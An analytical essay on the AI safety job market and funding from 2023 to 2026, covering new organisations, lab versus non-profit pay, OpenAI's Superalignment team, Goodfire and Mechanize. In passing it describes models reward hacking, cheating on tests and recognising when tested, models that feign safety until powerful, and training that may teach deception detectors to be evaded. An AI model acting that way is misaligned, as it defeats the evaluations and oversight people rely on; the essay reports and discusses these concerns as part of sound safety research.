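Four months after the launch, *There should be more AI safety orgs* (Hobbhahn, 2023) argued that the field was wasting able people because it had nowhere to employ them. Hobbhahn admitted that he was biased, because he had just founded an organisation.

His main evidence came from hiring. Apollo had no long track record, but he thought its applicants alone could staff a handful of new organisations. He had also seen training programmes, non-profits and labs reject people he considered good enough. He guessed that the field had twice as many able people as places if he counted those who could contribute within a month of starting, and 20 times as many if he counted those who could do so within six months with decent mentoring. He had no solid method for this estimate and kept some of his evidence confidential.

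Two months later, Hobbhahn wrote in *Experiences and learnings from both sides of the AI safety job market* (2023) that he had conducted 70 to 100 interviews that year and that there were "way more good applicants than positions". In 2022 he had applied to five or six organisations and reached the last stage at several, without getting an offer. In each case he thought the organisation had hired someone better.

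A commenter on his September post had led a machine learning team in industry, then spent a year and a half doing alignment research alone while organisations turned him down. He later added that the post had helped him find a good position.

These accounts make it plausible that the field was turning away capable people, but they can't support a figure as high as 20. One person who applies to six organisations can add six rejections to the total. Reaching the higher figure would also require more mentors, who were already scarce.

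Hobbhahn thought that working alone on grants suited only a few of the people turned away, and only for a while. People with families or established careers rarely want to live from one short grant to the next, and most people work better with colleagues. From what he had seen, women were less willing than men to work this way. Grants were also hard to get. Thomas Kwa, another commenter, reported that fewer than half of the latest group at the training programme MATS had received funding for independent research. Vaidehi Agarwalla replied that this might not be a bad thing, since junior researchers find it very hard to do good work alone.

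Hobbhahn doubted that existing organisations could hire fast enough. He compared alignment with the Manhattan Project, which employed 130,000 people, and the Apollo space programme, which employed 400,000. If alignment was as hard and had 100 to 500 full-time workers, it would need roughly a thousand times as many. He wanted the field to grow tenfold every two years because he expected transformative AI by 2033. He thought existing organisations might grow tenfold in four years, but probably not in two.

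Hobbhahn called this part of his argument fairly speculative. Both projects had to build enormous factories or machines, and it isn't clear that alignment needs workers on the same scale. The field has grown far more slowly than he wanted. Technical safety staff roughly doubled between the 2022 and 2025 estimates, and at that pace a tenfold increase would take ten years.

Leopold Aschenbrenner similarly estimated in 2023 that there were plausibly 100,000 researchers working on AI capabilities and about 300 on alignment. The first number is a guess based partly on the 30,000 people who attended one machine learning conference in 2021, many of whom don't work on anything close to a frontier model. He also counted about 7 of OpenAI's 400 people on its team working on how to align systems more capable than humans.

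Aschenbrenner thought most existing research avoided the central problem. Unlike Hobbhahn, he called for billion-dollar projects led by the best machine learning researchers.

Finally, Hobbhahn argued that little would be lost even if more than half of the new groups failed. He reasoned that most of the people in them would not have worked on alignment otherwise, and some might have joined capabilities teams. They could also take their experience to another organisation afterwards. He suggested starter grants of $250,000 to $500,000, enough to fund five people for six months.

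### Whether funders could support new groups

The weakest part of the argument is its claim that little is lost when an organisation fails, because the money and grantmakers' time could have been used elsewhere. One starter grant would have paid for 7 to 13 average grants from the Long-Term Future Fund.

Ajeya Cotra wrote in the comments on *There should be more AI safety orgs* that she was short of time because she was the only person at Open Philanthropy whose main job was funding technical safety research, and she had no team. She started in November 2022 and spent her first few months on applicants who had lost funding from FTX. She had since avoided open calls for proposals because she couldn't have kept up with the response. She also set a higher standard for funding someone to start an organisation than for funding the same person's training, because new organisations with young founders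 often led to complications.

Researchers told Hobbhahn that funding was scarce, while large funders told him they wanted to spend much more on AI safety. Cotra's comment largely explains this apparent conflict, at least for Open Philanthropy, which had money for more grants but too few people to choose them. Smaller funds had good applications that they could not afford to fund.

Kwa saw the shortage of money as the main obstacle, noting that the Center for AI Safety couldn't afford to hire. Agarwalla objected that an organisation's inability to hire shows a harmful shortage only if its work is good enough to deserve the money. Kwa defended the Center's papers, but later added that the impact of such organisations was too uncertain to establish that money was the bottleneck.

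Ben West, another commenter, suspected that most people capable of founding an organisation would do more good as managers in an existing one. He pointed out that large companies tend to grow by about the same percentage as small ones, and so add more people. Hobbhahn replied that safety organisations were hiring too slowly to give a new manager much of a team, and that someone with a different research plan might not fit into any of them. Another reader had asked several organisations why they didn't expand. They said that larger groups are harder to manage and slower to change direction, and that one project's mistakes can damage the reputation of the other projects.

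### Leaders and ideas

Hobbhahn agreed that good research leaders were rare, but thought people could learn the job by doing it. He knew several people who had never led research but who he thought could run a group of three to ten, though they would make many mistakes at first. Many of the people best able to teach them worked at the big labs and had little reason to leave. Cotra's experience with inexperienced founders suggests that learning this way has greater drawbacks than he allowed. Neither gave figures for how often such groups fail.

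Other critics thought the field lacked good research plans, and that organisations would form once it had them. Hobbhahn answered that a new group could spend its first year repeating or extending other people's work, and would develop its own ideas in time. One reader objected that this would put still more people on already popular approaches, and wanted newcomers to have time to understand the problem more deeply and find new approaches.

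A board member of FAR AI, a young non-profit, said that a few approaches, such as RLHF and interpretability, had large teams, while many others had only one to three people each. The board member thought some of these neglected ideas could support much larger projects, but no institution was backing them. FAR AI therefore hired engineers and junior researchers to work with outside researchers who had a plan, and intended to invest more in the projects that succeeded. One project looked for ways to defeat programs that played games better than any human.

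Hobbhahn described people who had nowhere to work, while FAR had ideas but too few people to pursue them. Matching the two would partly address both problems without every researcher having to found an organisation, but FAR needed money to hire. In September 2023, Kwa reported that FAR could afford to hire only one engineer over the following few months.

### Quality, side effects and the labs

Growth may also make a field worse. A commenter on Wentworth's post argued that a field's typical researchers, more than its best ones, determine which work succeeds. For example, if most psychologists can't recognise bad statistics, badly designed studies become famous. The commenter expected $100 billion of government money to fill alignment with people doing useless work, who would then judge each other's grant applications. Alignment also has no test comparable to the clinical trials that show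 which cancer treatments work.

Someone replied that alignment had fewer researchers than a relatively small field like linguistics, so it was nowhere near the point where more money stops helping. This is convincing for the sums available in 2023, when the two funds were rejecting work their own assessors considered good. It is less convincing for rapid growth on the scale Hobbhahn wanted, which was a thousand times as many people.

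Some argued that only a few exceptional researchers matter and that they find jobs anyway. Hobbhahn replied that nobody can reliably identify them in advance, and that even exceptional people achieve more with a team.

New organisations might also speed up AI. Hobbhahn thought an organisation with less than about $50 million couldn't train a model near the frontier, but he accepted that some safety work, such as building AI agents to test them, also advances capabilities. He recommended asking trusted outsiders about this trade-off and publishing selectively. A small budget offers limited protection, because a small group can still publish work that a lab uses. In the discussion of *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding constrained right now*, a Long-Term Future Fund manager declined to promise that donations would do more good than harm, and said the most obvious danger was advancing capabilities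 more than safety.

Hobbhahn had also heard the worry that new organisations would keep talented people away from the labs' safety teams. He replied that labs had more money, status, computing power and mentors, and could probably hire anyone they wanted. If he is right, new organisations partly serve as training grounds for the labs. He saw value in that, and said that even on the least favourable view Redwood Research had produced many talented researchers. But it would be discouraging for anyone who wants more alignment research outside the labs, because losing experienced staff does the most harm to young organisations.

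Of the 70 technical organisations in the 2025 count, 25 were founded in 2023 or 2024. The count includes almost no organisations that had closed, so it doesn't show how many attempts failed or what happened to their staff.

Apollo Research was one of those that lasted. According to Apollo, in its first year its interpretability team published three papers, while other staff advised governments and developed tests for the abilities a model would need to deceive people. It received a further $2,178,700, according to Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research General Support*. By late 2025 Apollo was hiring staff in London and Washington, including a specialist to manage its work with US intelligence agencies.

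## 2023 to 2026: what draws safety researchers to the frontier labs

In 2023 Marius Hobbhahn thought the frontier labs could probably hire any safety researcher they wanted. By 2026 several non-profits paid salaries close to the labs', but they still had no company shares to offer and needed a lab's permission to study its newest models before release.

### Salary and shares

In late 2023 the non-profit METR advertised jobs at $158,000 to $276,000 a year. By March 2026 its listing *Member of Technical Staff Research* offered $250,000 to $450,000, and possibly much more for exceptional people. That summer its listing *Member of Technical Staff Evaluation Execution* offered $286,000 to $503,000. Both ends of the range rose by about 80% in under three years, though the jobs were not identical.

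Anthropic and OpenAI advertised similar salaries for alignment researchers. Anthropic offered $350,000 to $500,000 in *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* (2026). OpenAI offered $295,000 to $445,000 in *Researcher, Misalignment Research* (2026) and $250,000 to $445,000 in *Researcher, Alignment Oversight* (2026).

Pay at other independent employers varies widely. According to *Redwood Research*, a page on the job board of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Redwood has at most ten employees and lists two research jobs at $350,000 to $850,000. That range may include more than salary. Anthropic advertised the same range in *Research Engineer Frontier Red Team Autonomy*, for a job testing models for dangerous abilities. FAR AI's *Research Scientist* offered much less, at $120,000 to $190,000.

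Shares make the biggest difference to pay. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) estimated that most researchers at frontier labs earn around $1 million a year in total, the most sought-after earn over $30 million, and researchers in temporary university posts earn about $50,000. These are rough figures for AI researchers in general, and safety researchers may earn less.

Company-wide averages are similar in size. Anthropic's reported cost of $106,920 per employee per month comes to about $1.28 million a year. Intelligibberish's *The AI Talent War* (2026), a less reliable source, puts OpenAI's average share award in 2025 at $1.5 million. A few very large packages can raise such averages a lot. Meta reportedly offered one researcher $250 million over four years, according to *How Sky-High AI Pay Warps Science* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026). Sanders and Schneier worry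 that pay on this scale is drawing experts out of universities.

Suppose a researcher has offers from METR and from Anthropic's alignment team, each in the middle of its advertised range. The table uses Epoch AI's figure of $1 million as a rough guess at the total Anthropic package.

| | METR | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Advertised salary | $286,000–$503,000 | $350,000–$500,000 |
| Middle of the range | $394,500 | $425,000 |
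| Shares, per year | None | About $575,000 |
| Total per year | $394,500 | About $1 million |
| Total over four years | About $1.6 million | About $4 million |

The salaries differ by only 7%, and METR could make up some of that by matching an employee's pension contributions up to 8% of salary, as it promises in *Careers*. Nearly all of the $2.4 million gap therefore comes from shares, whose value nobody knows in advance. If they are worth half the assumed value, the gap is still about $1.3 million.

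The researcher could take the Anthropic job and give the extra money away, and Anthropic offers to match some donations of shares. Before tax, the extra $605,500 a year would pay for one and a half researchers at METR, if METR could find them. Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI in 2022 and founded METR, says it can already raise the money it needs but is limited by the supply of people. She would like a team many times larger than the current 35, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese report of a Business Insider interview. If she is right, METR would gain more from the researcher than from the donation.

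### Computing power, access and colleagues

A safety team inside a lab can use the company's chips without applying for a grant, and can study a model while it is still in training. Outside researchers usually start later and with fewer resources. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that outside testers often share a single connection to a new model, with a cap on its use.

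A cap like this can rule out a thorough test. If the test takes 5,000 attempts and five groups share a connection that allows 500 a day, each group gets 100 a day and needs 50 days. By then the company may well have released the model. Some evaluators negotiated much fuller access in late 2026, but most outside researchers have far less.

Labs offer newcomers well-known colleagues to learn from, although the gap between labs and independent organisations has narrowed. Several of METR's staff, for example, had worked on alignment by 2019, at places including OpenAI and Berkeley. Status is a bigger problem for new organisations than for established ones. *AI safety undervalues founders* argues that prestige, pay and access to advisers go mostly to people in research roles. Someone capable of starting an organisation therefore has good reason to join an existing team instead, whether at a lab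 or a non-profit.

A lab job also doesn't depend on renewing a grant. That matters most to junior researchers, since experienced ones can easily find another job. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reported that labs found it almost as hard to keep top researchers as to hire them, even with enormous pay, prestigious titles and vast computing power. But most of these researchers move to another lab, so the turnover does little to help independent organisations recruit.

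### Incentives on people and on organisations

An analysis from early 2023 treated the choice between alignment and capabilities work as an economics problem, starting with a selfish researcher. Economists infer from what people pay for small reductions in their risk of dying that the average person values their own life at about $6.5 million. If the researcher sees a 5% chance of reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe by five percentage points, the expected reduction is 0.25 percentage points, which is worth $16,250 to them (0.25% of $6.5 million).

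A doctoral student in alignment on $35,000 a year who could have earned $123,000 as a programmer gives up $440,000 over five years, so a purely selfish person would take the programming job.

The result changes if the researcher cares about other people. If 150 acquaintances each matter a tenth as much as the researcher does, the benefit rises to about $244,000. The analysis also allowed for AI researchers being richer than average, and so willing to pay perhaps five times as much for safety, which raises the benefit to $1.2 million. For someone who values all 8 billion people equally, it is in the hundreds of trillions of dollars. The calculation can support either choice, depending on how much the researcher cares about strangers.

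The pressure on organisations is much clearer, because alignment work earns money for investors only where it improves a product. A lab that spends heavily on safety risks falling behind one that doesn't. According to the analysis, OpenAI and DeepMind had both started with safety missions and moved towards commercial work, whereas no organisation founded to advance capabilities had moved towards safety.

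It considered the objections that much of the investment pays for products built on existing models, not for new research, and that those products need alignment techniques such as RLHF. It accepted that both might be true but still expected sales of those products to pay for the next generation of models.

The 2023 analysis had no separate salary figures for alignment and capabilities work. The 2026 adverts weaken its argument about individuals, because an experienced researcher can now work for METR on a very comfortable salary, but they don't change the pressure on companies. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team for METR in 2026, wrote in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that every frontier company underinvests in safety because falling behind would hurt it too much. A researcher who cares little about money can therefore still end up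 working under commercial pressure.

People may also adjust their beliefs to suit their careers. One forum commenter was suspicious of the view that ordinary machine learning will solve alignment, because that view lets people take enjoyable, well-paid jobs at AI companies without feeling guilty. Another had heard the same complaint about theorists, who supposedly prefer a pleasant non-profit job to tough competition in mainstream AI, and found it unconvincing in both cases. Neither accusation is much evidence of whether the belief is true.

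### The job market in 2026

The fullest account of the job market is a spring 2026 review of posts on hiring in AI safety. It forecast that research training programmes would produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, three or four times the number of technical safety staff in the 2025 count. Many of these programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants.

Despite all these graduates, employers struggle to fill several kinds of job:

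- Experienced researchers who can supervise others, and research managers in particular. Because supervisors are scarce, organisations prefer juniors who can already work on their own.
- Information security specialists. Nearly half of the lab jobs on 80,000 Hours' board required security skills, but few programmes teach them to people entering AI safety.
- Senior operations staff, who hire people and keep a growing organisation running. Candidates tend to have either the experience or a commitment to AI safety, but not both.
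- People who understand both the technology and government, though here the reviewer found very little recent evidence.

MATS reports that 80% of the people who took part before 2025 went on to work in AI safety, and that 10% founded an organisation. The figure was also about 80% in a summary covering several programmes, although its compiler gave reasons to doubt it. Neither figure separates the labs from independent organisations, so we can't tell how many graduates joined the labs. MATS is unusually prestigious, and graduates of shorter or remote programmes are probably less likely to find work in the field.

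The review supports few firm conclusions about the market as a whole. Many of its sources were old, and a few people, mostly at MATS and Coefficient Giving, had written a large share of them. The reviewer had been in the field for only four months, and found anecdotes but no solid data on whether AI safety has too few founders.

Barnes's experience is consistent with the shortage of senior people. METR has to assess the labs' arguments that their models are safe, and those arguments increasingly depend on details of how the labs trained the models. Barnes wrote that METR therefore needs people who might otherwise work at a lab, and must compete with the labs for them.

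New laws could make the shortage worse. A Massachusetts bill would require yearly audits of AI companies and independent assessments of catastrophic risk about every four months. Irwin (2026) writes in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* that too few people have the right skills for such a regime, and that training more may take longer than many of its supporters realise.

### OpenAI's Superalignment team

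In July 2023 OpenAI made the largest public promise of computing power for alignment by any lab so far. It set up a team called Superalignment under Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who had worked on RLHF since 2017. They gave themselves four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning AI much smarter than people. Their main idea was to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one and run many copies of it.

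OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured up to that point, spread over four years. This was a fixed amount, so its share of OpenAI's total would shrink as the company secured more. If a company's computing power doubles every year, a fifth of the 2023 total is a tenth of the 2024 total and 2.5% of the 2026 total.

The team did produce research that outsiders could not have done, because only OpenAI could train GPT-4 in the way the work required. In an experiment published in December 2023, a model about as capable as GPT-2 labelled training data for the much stronger GPT-4. The weak model stood in for people trying to supervise AI smarter than themselves. Despite learning from flawed labels, GPT-4 performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on language tasks, well above the weak model but below its full ability.

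Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune, citing people familiar with the team, reported that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and never came close to delivering the promised share of computing power. Leike went to Anthropic to continue similar work.

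OpenAI continued to do alignment research, as its 2026 job adverts show. But a researcher who joins a lab for its computing power depends on the company to keep providing it. Even Sutskever, one of the most senior people at OpenAI, could not ensure that the company would do so.

### Product pressure, ambition and public criticism

A lab's safety researchers have to check its next model before release, which means working to deadlines. In its 2026 advert, Anthropic lists such checks among the alignment team's topics, along with defences against misuse and longer-term work such as training AI systems to do alignment research. But the company wants people to work together on a few large projects rather than on "smaller and more specific puzzles", which may be hard for someone with an unusual idea of their own.

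Dan Braun, an interpretability researcher, complained in 2026 that both jobs and funding discourage ambitious research. He wanted to thank the people who had attempted it without high pay or much recognition, including those whose projects had failed. His examples of ambitious research included theories of how deep learning works, the kind of mathematics MIRI did, and Steven Byrnes's research on AI that works like a brain. He guessed that Byrnes could earn more than ten times as much doing less ambitious work at a lab.

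One person who replied agreed about jobs but not about funding, saying that AI companies push people towards problems that matter now. On funding, a Coefficient Giving employee said that the foundation had made about $40 million of grants over the previous year for mathematical research intended to give stronger guarantees of safety. This was more than it had spent on its two main calls for proposals in 2023 and 2024.

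Others thought that incentives were not the main problem. One wrote that perhaps only a few dozen people can properly judge an ambitious proposal, and that most of them have strong opinions and prefer other projects. Another had noticed that people who try to be ambitious often do worse research, because they ignore interesting questions that they don't yet know how to scale up. Braun accepted that grantmakers might have no easy remedy, and said that all the directions he had named already had some funding.

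The $40 million is good evidence against the complaint about funding, at least for mathematical work. The complaint about jobs is stronger, though nobody measured how many people had dropped an ambitious project to join a lab. How much those departures matter depends on how valuable the projects were. The person who agreed with Braun about jobs thought interpretability, one of his examples, had probably been bad for the field because its researchers could have done something more useful.

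Working at a lab can also make it harder to criticise the company in public. On Braun's forum page, someone proposed setting a day for staff at all the labs to say what they expected from superintelligence. The proposer thought most of them kept quiet because they feared their employer's reaction, didn't want to stand out, or weren't the kind of people who post. One reader doubted staff could describe their forecasts in any detail without hinting at confidential information. Another thought nobody would go first without friends willing to take the same risk.

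Shares can add to the pressure. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the terms after the report. In the example above, such a clause would have put most of the researcher's Anthropic pay at risk.

Lab employees do sometimes speak out. In July 2026 more than 1,300 of them signed an open letter warning that AI might be developing faster than people can control, according to 金融界. But signing with so many others is much safer than criticising one's own employer alone. Outsiders also face limits on what they can say. One reader of the speaking-day proposal thought auditors needed to be more careful than lab staff, because companies have to trust them with access.

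### Anthropic's promise to pause

Many safety researchers who were wary of the labs made an exception for Anthropic, partly because of its promises. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, the company committed to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. It dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026.

A company that pauses alone may well hand the lead to less careful rivals, but no lab can use its lead for alignment research without pausing. Someone considering a job at Anthropic now has to rely on its leaders' judgement, whereas before they could be held to a public rule. A researcher who thinks those leaders need colleagues who will argue for caution might see the change as a reason to join.

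On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Center accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February decision. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reported that the signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The Center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

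The statement makes a job at Anthropic a little less respectable among people who worry about AI. It is weaker evidence about the company itself, because the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, and they are very unlikely to have all had the same objection. It also doesn't show that another employer is safer, so a researcher could agree with all of it and still think Anthropic is the best of the labs.

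### The case for joining a lab

Someone has to build safety methods into the models that people use. A researcher outside the labs who finds a way to reduce sycophancy can publish it and hope that a lab adopts it. Inside a lab, the same researcher can add it to the next training run, see whether it still works on a much larger model, and fix it when it fails. A method that works in a paper may need months of this work before it is useful in a product.

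Researchers also need the newest models to study some questions, as they did for the GPT-4 experiment. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that models increasingly cheat on tests and recognise when they are being tested. Someone who can inspect a model's internal activity and review its training is much more likely to find out why.

Safety researchers also join the labs to influence their colleagues. One forum commenter guessed that if the fifth of capabilities researchers most worried about alignment all left to work on it, this might slow AI down by 5 to 10%. But the researchers left behind would be those who cared least, and nobody nearby would be urging them to take the risk seriously when dangerous systems came close. The same argument applies at least as well to a lab's safety team.

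Urgency is another reason to join a lab. Benton expects that AI agents smarter than anyone alive may exist within a couple of years. If so, a new organisation may spend most of the remaining time hiring staff and negotiating access, while a lab's safety team can start work immediately. Researchers at frontier labs also learn things that are hard to learn elsewhere, and they can take that knowledge with them if they leave.

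### The case for staying outside

Researchers outside the labs can influence what the labs do. METR says Anthropic credited it for the lab's Responsible Scaling Policy, and the reports that AI companies publish with new models have included METR's measure of how long a task a model can complete. Redwood Research did much of the early work on AI control, the safe use of untrusted models, which Anthropic now lists as a topic in its advert for alignment researchers. Labs can therefore easily adopt ideas and measurements from small organisations, though methods that need a lot of adjustment during training are probably harder to adopt.

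The argument about influence is weaker than it looks because it assumes that worried employees can change what a company does when safety conflicts with its commercial interests. The Superalignment team is the clearest public test of this assumption, and it failed despite a written promise and a co-founder in charge. But there may be successes that outsiders never hear about, such as a release that someone delayed, so one public failure doesn't settle whether employees have this influence.

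A researcher should also consider who would otherwise do the job. If Anthropic's next candidate is 90% as good, a researcher who takes the job adds only the remaining 10%. If METR would leave its post empty, the same researcher adds all of their work there. In practice, METR may also have a second choice, and a lab may have nobody who can replace a leading expert. But Barnes's account of METR's hiring suggests that an experienced researcher is often harder to replace at a non-profit.

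Independence matters most for people who judge whether a lab's models are safe. The public has less reason to trust the verdict of an employee with $2 million in company shares, even if that employee is honest. METR had never accepted payment from frontier labs for running evaluations when Barnes described its funding. Resolution, the large non-profit, also chose to stay outside the labs.

In September 2026 International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* reported that Benton and Josh Engels of Google DeepMind were moving into independent safety research. Two departures are too few to show a trend, and labs still hire far more people than they lose this way, but the moves do suggest that the choice to work at a lab need not be permanent. METR needs people who know how labs train their models, and most of them will have learned this by working at one.

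## 2024 to 2025: startups, incubators and public money

After FTX collapsed, founders who wanted a large grant for alignment work had few places to apply besides Open Philanthropy. In 2024 and 2025, people who agreed with Hobbhahn's call for more organisations looked for other ways to fund them. They could start a company with investors' money, join an incubator that would introduce them to several funders, or apply to governments and groups of donors. The choice also affects who can later redirect the organisation's work.

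### The case for alignment startups

In 2024, people at a software consultancy made a detailed case for alignment startups. They had an interest in the matter because they hoped to turn their own business towards alignment and were about to offer $50,000 in seed money to safety companies. They argued first that investors who would never donate to alignment research may still buy part of a company that does it. If the company succeeds, its staff may become rich enough to fund other projects, and if it fails, they have at least learned to work together.

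They also thought investors might pay for expensive, unusual experiments that existing organisations avoid. One of their examples was OpenAI, which never gave its safety team the computing power it had promised. They expected customers to provide quick feedback, which alignment research lacks. Nobody can easily tell whether a theory about aligning superintelligence is making progress, but a firm that sells a tool for one small part of the problem soon finds out if the tool doesn't work.

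The most important claim is that some safety work pays for itself. The alignment tax is the money, speed or performance lost by making a system safe. Suppose a safety method costs a lab $1 million to install and drives away $2 million of business. The tax is $3 million, and the lab has a commercial reason to skip the method. If the method instead brings in $5 million of new business, the tax is minus $4 million, and the lab will probably adopt it without legal or moral pressure.

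RLHF is the usual example of a negative tax. One critic thought it was a bad example, because a method that makes AI more valuable leads companies to build more of it. Developers could use RLHF to train a model to catch spam or to write more convincing spam, and the second is probably easier. The startups' advocates replied that companies were racing ahead anyway, and that without such training a chatbot might explain how to make anthrax to anyone who asked. That is a good answer about misuse, but it doesn't refute the argument that RLHF leads companies to build more AI.

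Relying on customers also limits what a company can work on. People will pay for a chatbot that invents fewer facts, because they have seen chatbots do this. It is much harder to sell protection against a model that pretends to be safe until it is powerful enough to stop, because no customer has yet lost money to one. The advocates called this a serious worry. They hoped some methods would keep working as models improved, and thought the ones that failed would at least give people convincing evidence of the danger.

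They accepted that a startup might also speed up AI by finding better algorithms, increasing demand or gradually turning into a capabilities company. They expected the effect to be negligible compared with the work of the far larger number of people who advance capabilities on purpose. They also cited their own survey of more than 100 grant-funded alignment researchers, about 70% of whom rejected the statement that research with some probability of advancing capabilities should not be done. This supports startups less than it seems to, because almost any research has some probability of advancing capabilities. A researcher could reject the statement and still think most alignment startups are a bad idea.

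### Goodfire

Goodfire, an interpretability company in San Francisco, is a good test of this argument. Eric Ho and Dan Balsam, both engineers, founded it in 2024 with Tom McGrath, who had co-founded DeepMind's interpretability team. According to Contrary Research, McGrath left Google that March and wanted to make interpretability useful by starting a company.

The advocates were right about capital. Goodfire raised $50 million within a year of its founding from a group led by Menlo Ventures, according to its *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*. Early in 2026 it raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to its *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*. Together, the two rounds are more than 50 times what Apollo Research received in its two grants from Open Philanthropy.

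Some of this money has clearly paid for safety research. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes a signal inside models that accompanies reward hacking, or cheating to get a high score instead of doing the task. The researchers built detectors that pick up the signal as it happens. Other projects are more about science or better products. Goodfire's researchers found a new class of markers for detecting Alzheimer's disease by examining a biological model built by the company Prima Mente. They also used interpretability while training a language model to halve the rate at which it invented facts.

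Using interpretability in training is controversial because many researchers want to keep it as an independent check. If developers train a model until a detector stops finding signs of deception in its internal activity, the model may have stopped deceiving people, or it may have learned to deceive them in a way the detector misses. The developers can no longer tell which, so some people in AI safety call this kind of training "the most forbidden technique".

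Goodfire proposes a different method, called intentional design, in which developers would use interpretability to predict what a model will learn from each piece of training data, then change the training so that it learns only what they want. For example, customer-service conversations might teach a model both to be polite and to agree with whatever a customer says. The developers would keep the politeness and block the agreement. This puts less direct pressure on a model to fool a detector, but nobody has shown that it removes the pressure altogether.

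*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* defends the research as normal safety work that FAR AI and others had also done. Its author doesn't know whether using such methods on frontier models would be good overall, but thinks it would be a mistake not to find out. This is a sound defence of the research, but the critics were mainly worried that Goodfire would sell the method to frontier labs before anyone knew whether using it would be good overall.

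McGrath answered them in forum comments. He said he would endorse using the method in a frontier lab's training only if somebody found a strong solution to the loss of the independent check. He also promised that Goodfire would not work on self-improving superintelligence. He thought the leading labs were unlikely customers, because there are few of them, each would want exclusive rights, and each could easily develop the technology itself.

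However, McGrath would not rule out the labs as customers. Goodfire might want to sell them tools for monitoring models, and a good alignment technique does no good if nobody uses it on the models that matter. The researcher with the sycophancy fix faced the same difficulty, but Goodfire also has investors who expect a return.

One critic expected the labs to get Goodfire's technology by buying the company. In November 2026 The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI had considered buying it. Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders had spoken to Goodfire several times that summer, while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* said the talks were about "a possible acquisition or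 partnership". Altman was particularly interested in the research of Nick Cammarata, who had worked at OpenAI before joining Goodfire.

OpenAI's interest supports the claim that safety work can be worth a lot of money. It also shows how quickly an alignment company could lose its independence. The reported price was at least four times Goodfire's valuation earlier in the year, and investors would find such an offer hard to refuse.

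In the same month, OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its four embedded assessors. OpenAI has rules for assessors on disclosing conflicts of interest and on cool-off periods. These may help, but anyone who owns shares in Goodfire has a reason to stay on good terms with a possible buyer. Goodfire's shareholders include Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival.

Goodfire's founders and investors can change its direction, and so could a buyer. Signalbase's *Goodfire Raises $150M Series B* describes it as a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a public purpose as well as profit. In the United States, usually only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty, so it gives little protection if they want a change. Staff who can speak freely are one of the few outside checks on a private company, and a further complaint was that Goodfire had asked employees to sign agreements not to criticise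 it, some of which were secret. McGrath replied that its standard contracts no longer included such a clause.

### Mechanize

In April 2025 Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil left Epoch AI, a research group that measures and forecasts AI progress, to found Mechanize. They planned to build simulated workplaces where AI agents could practise people's jobs, along with the tests and data needed to train the agents. Their stated aim was to automate the whole economy as soon as possible. Fortune reported that the company measured its market on its website by the total of all human wages, and that people online mocked Besiroglu and questioned Epoch AI's integrity. Mechanize's investors included Patrick Collison of the payments company Stripe and Jeff Dean of Google.

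Many people in AI safety felt that money meant to reduce risk had helped speed up AI. Open Philanthropy had funded Epoch AI, which had asked for donations and advertised jobs on a forum popular with people worried about AI risk. Critics doubted that anyone could produce cheap AI workers for the whole economy without also automating AI research.

The founders thought automation would bring abundance and much higher living standards, and that the usual arguments about AI risk were weak. They had said so in public well before they left. One commenter, who had invested in Mechanize, thought they had engaged with those arguments more than most people. Others asked whether Epoch AI had ever been a safety organisation, since people who want faster AI can use its forecasts just as easily as people who want slower AI.

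Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, wrote that he had helped start the group to gather evidence about AI and its risks, and had become more sceptical of the risks as he learned more. He supported faster AI development on balance, though he still worried about AI concentrating power in a few hands. He stressed that his colleagues held a range of views. In early 2023 the group was raising money to last until September 2025. One commenter wondered whether donors would have paid so far ahead if they had known how views there would change, and whether an organisation in that position should return unspent money. The commenter accepted, though, that the donors may have got the research they paid for.

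Mechanize is weak evidence that customers and investors pull alignment companies towards capabilities, because its founders intended to advance capabilities from the start. It is better evidence of a problem that non-profits share, which is that donors can pay for someone's expertise but have no say over what that person does with it later. Epoch AI's donors have no power over Mechanize, whose founders and investors decide its direction.

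### What incubators provide

Incubators help people start organisations, usually by finding them co-founders, advising them and introducing them to funders. Accelerators do much the same for existing teams. Founders who meet several possible funders this way depend less on any one of them, although the incubator itself also needs funding. At least one earlier attempt in this area, the Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project, had already closed.

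| Programme | What founders get | Organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Catalyze Impact | Help finding a co-founder, mentoring and introductions to funders | 11 in its London programme of winter 2024–25 |
| Seldon Lab | An accelerator for companies that work on the security of advanced AI | First group in 2025, including Lucid Computing |
| Halcyon Futures | Incubation, grants and investment, from a non-profit with its own venture fund | At least seven, including Goodfire, Transluce and Lucid Computing |
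| Entrepreneur First's defensive programme | A place to meet co-founders, and investment in chosen teams | A broad mix, only some of it related to AI safety |

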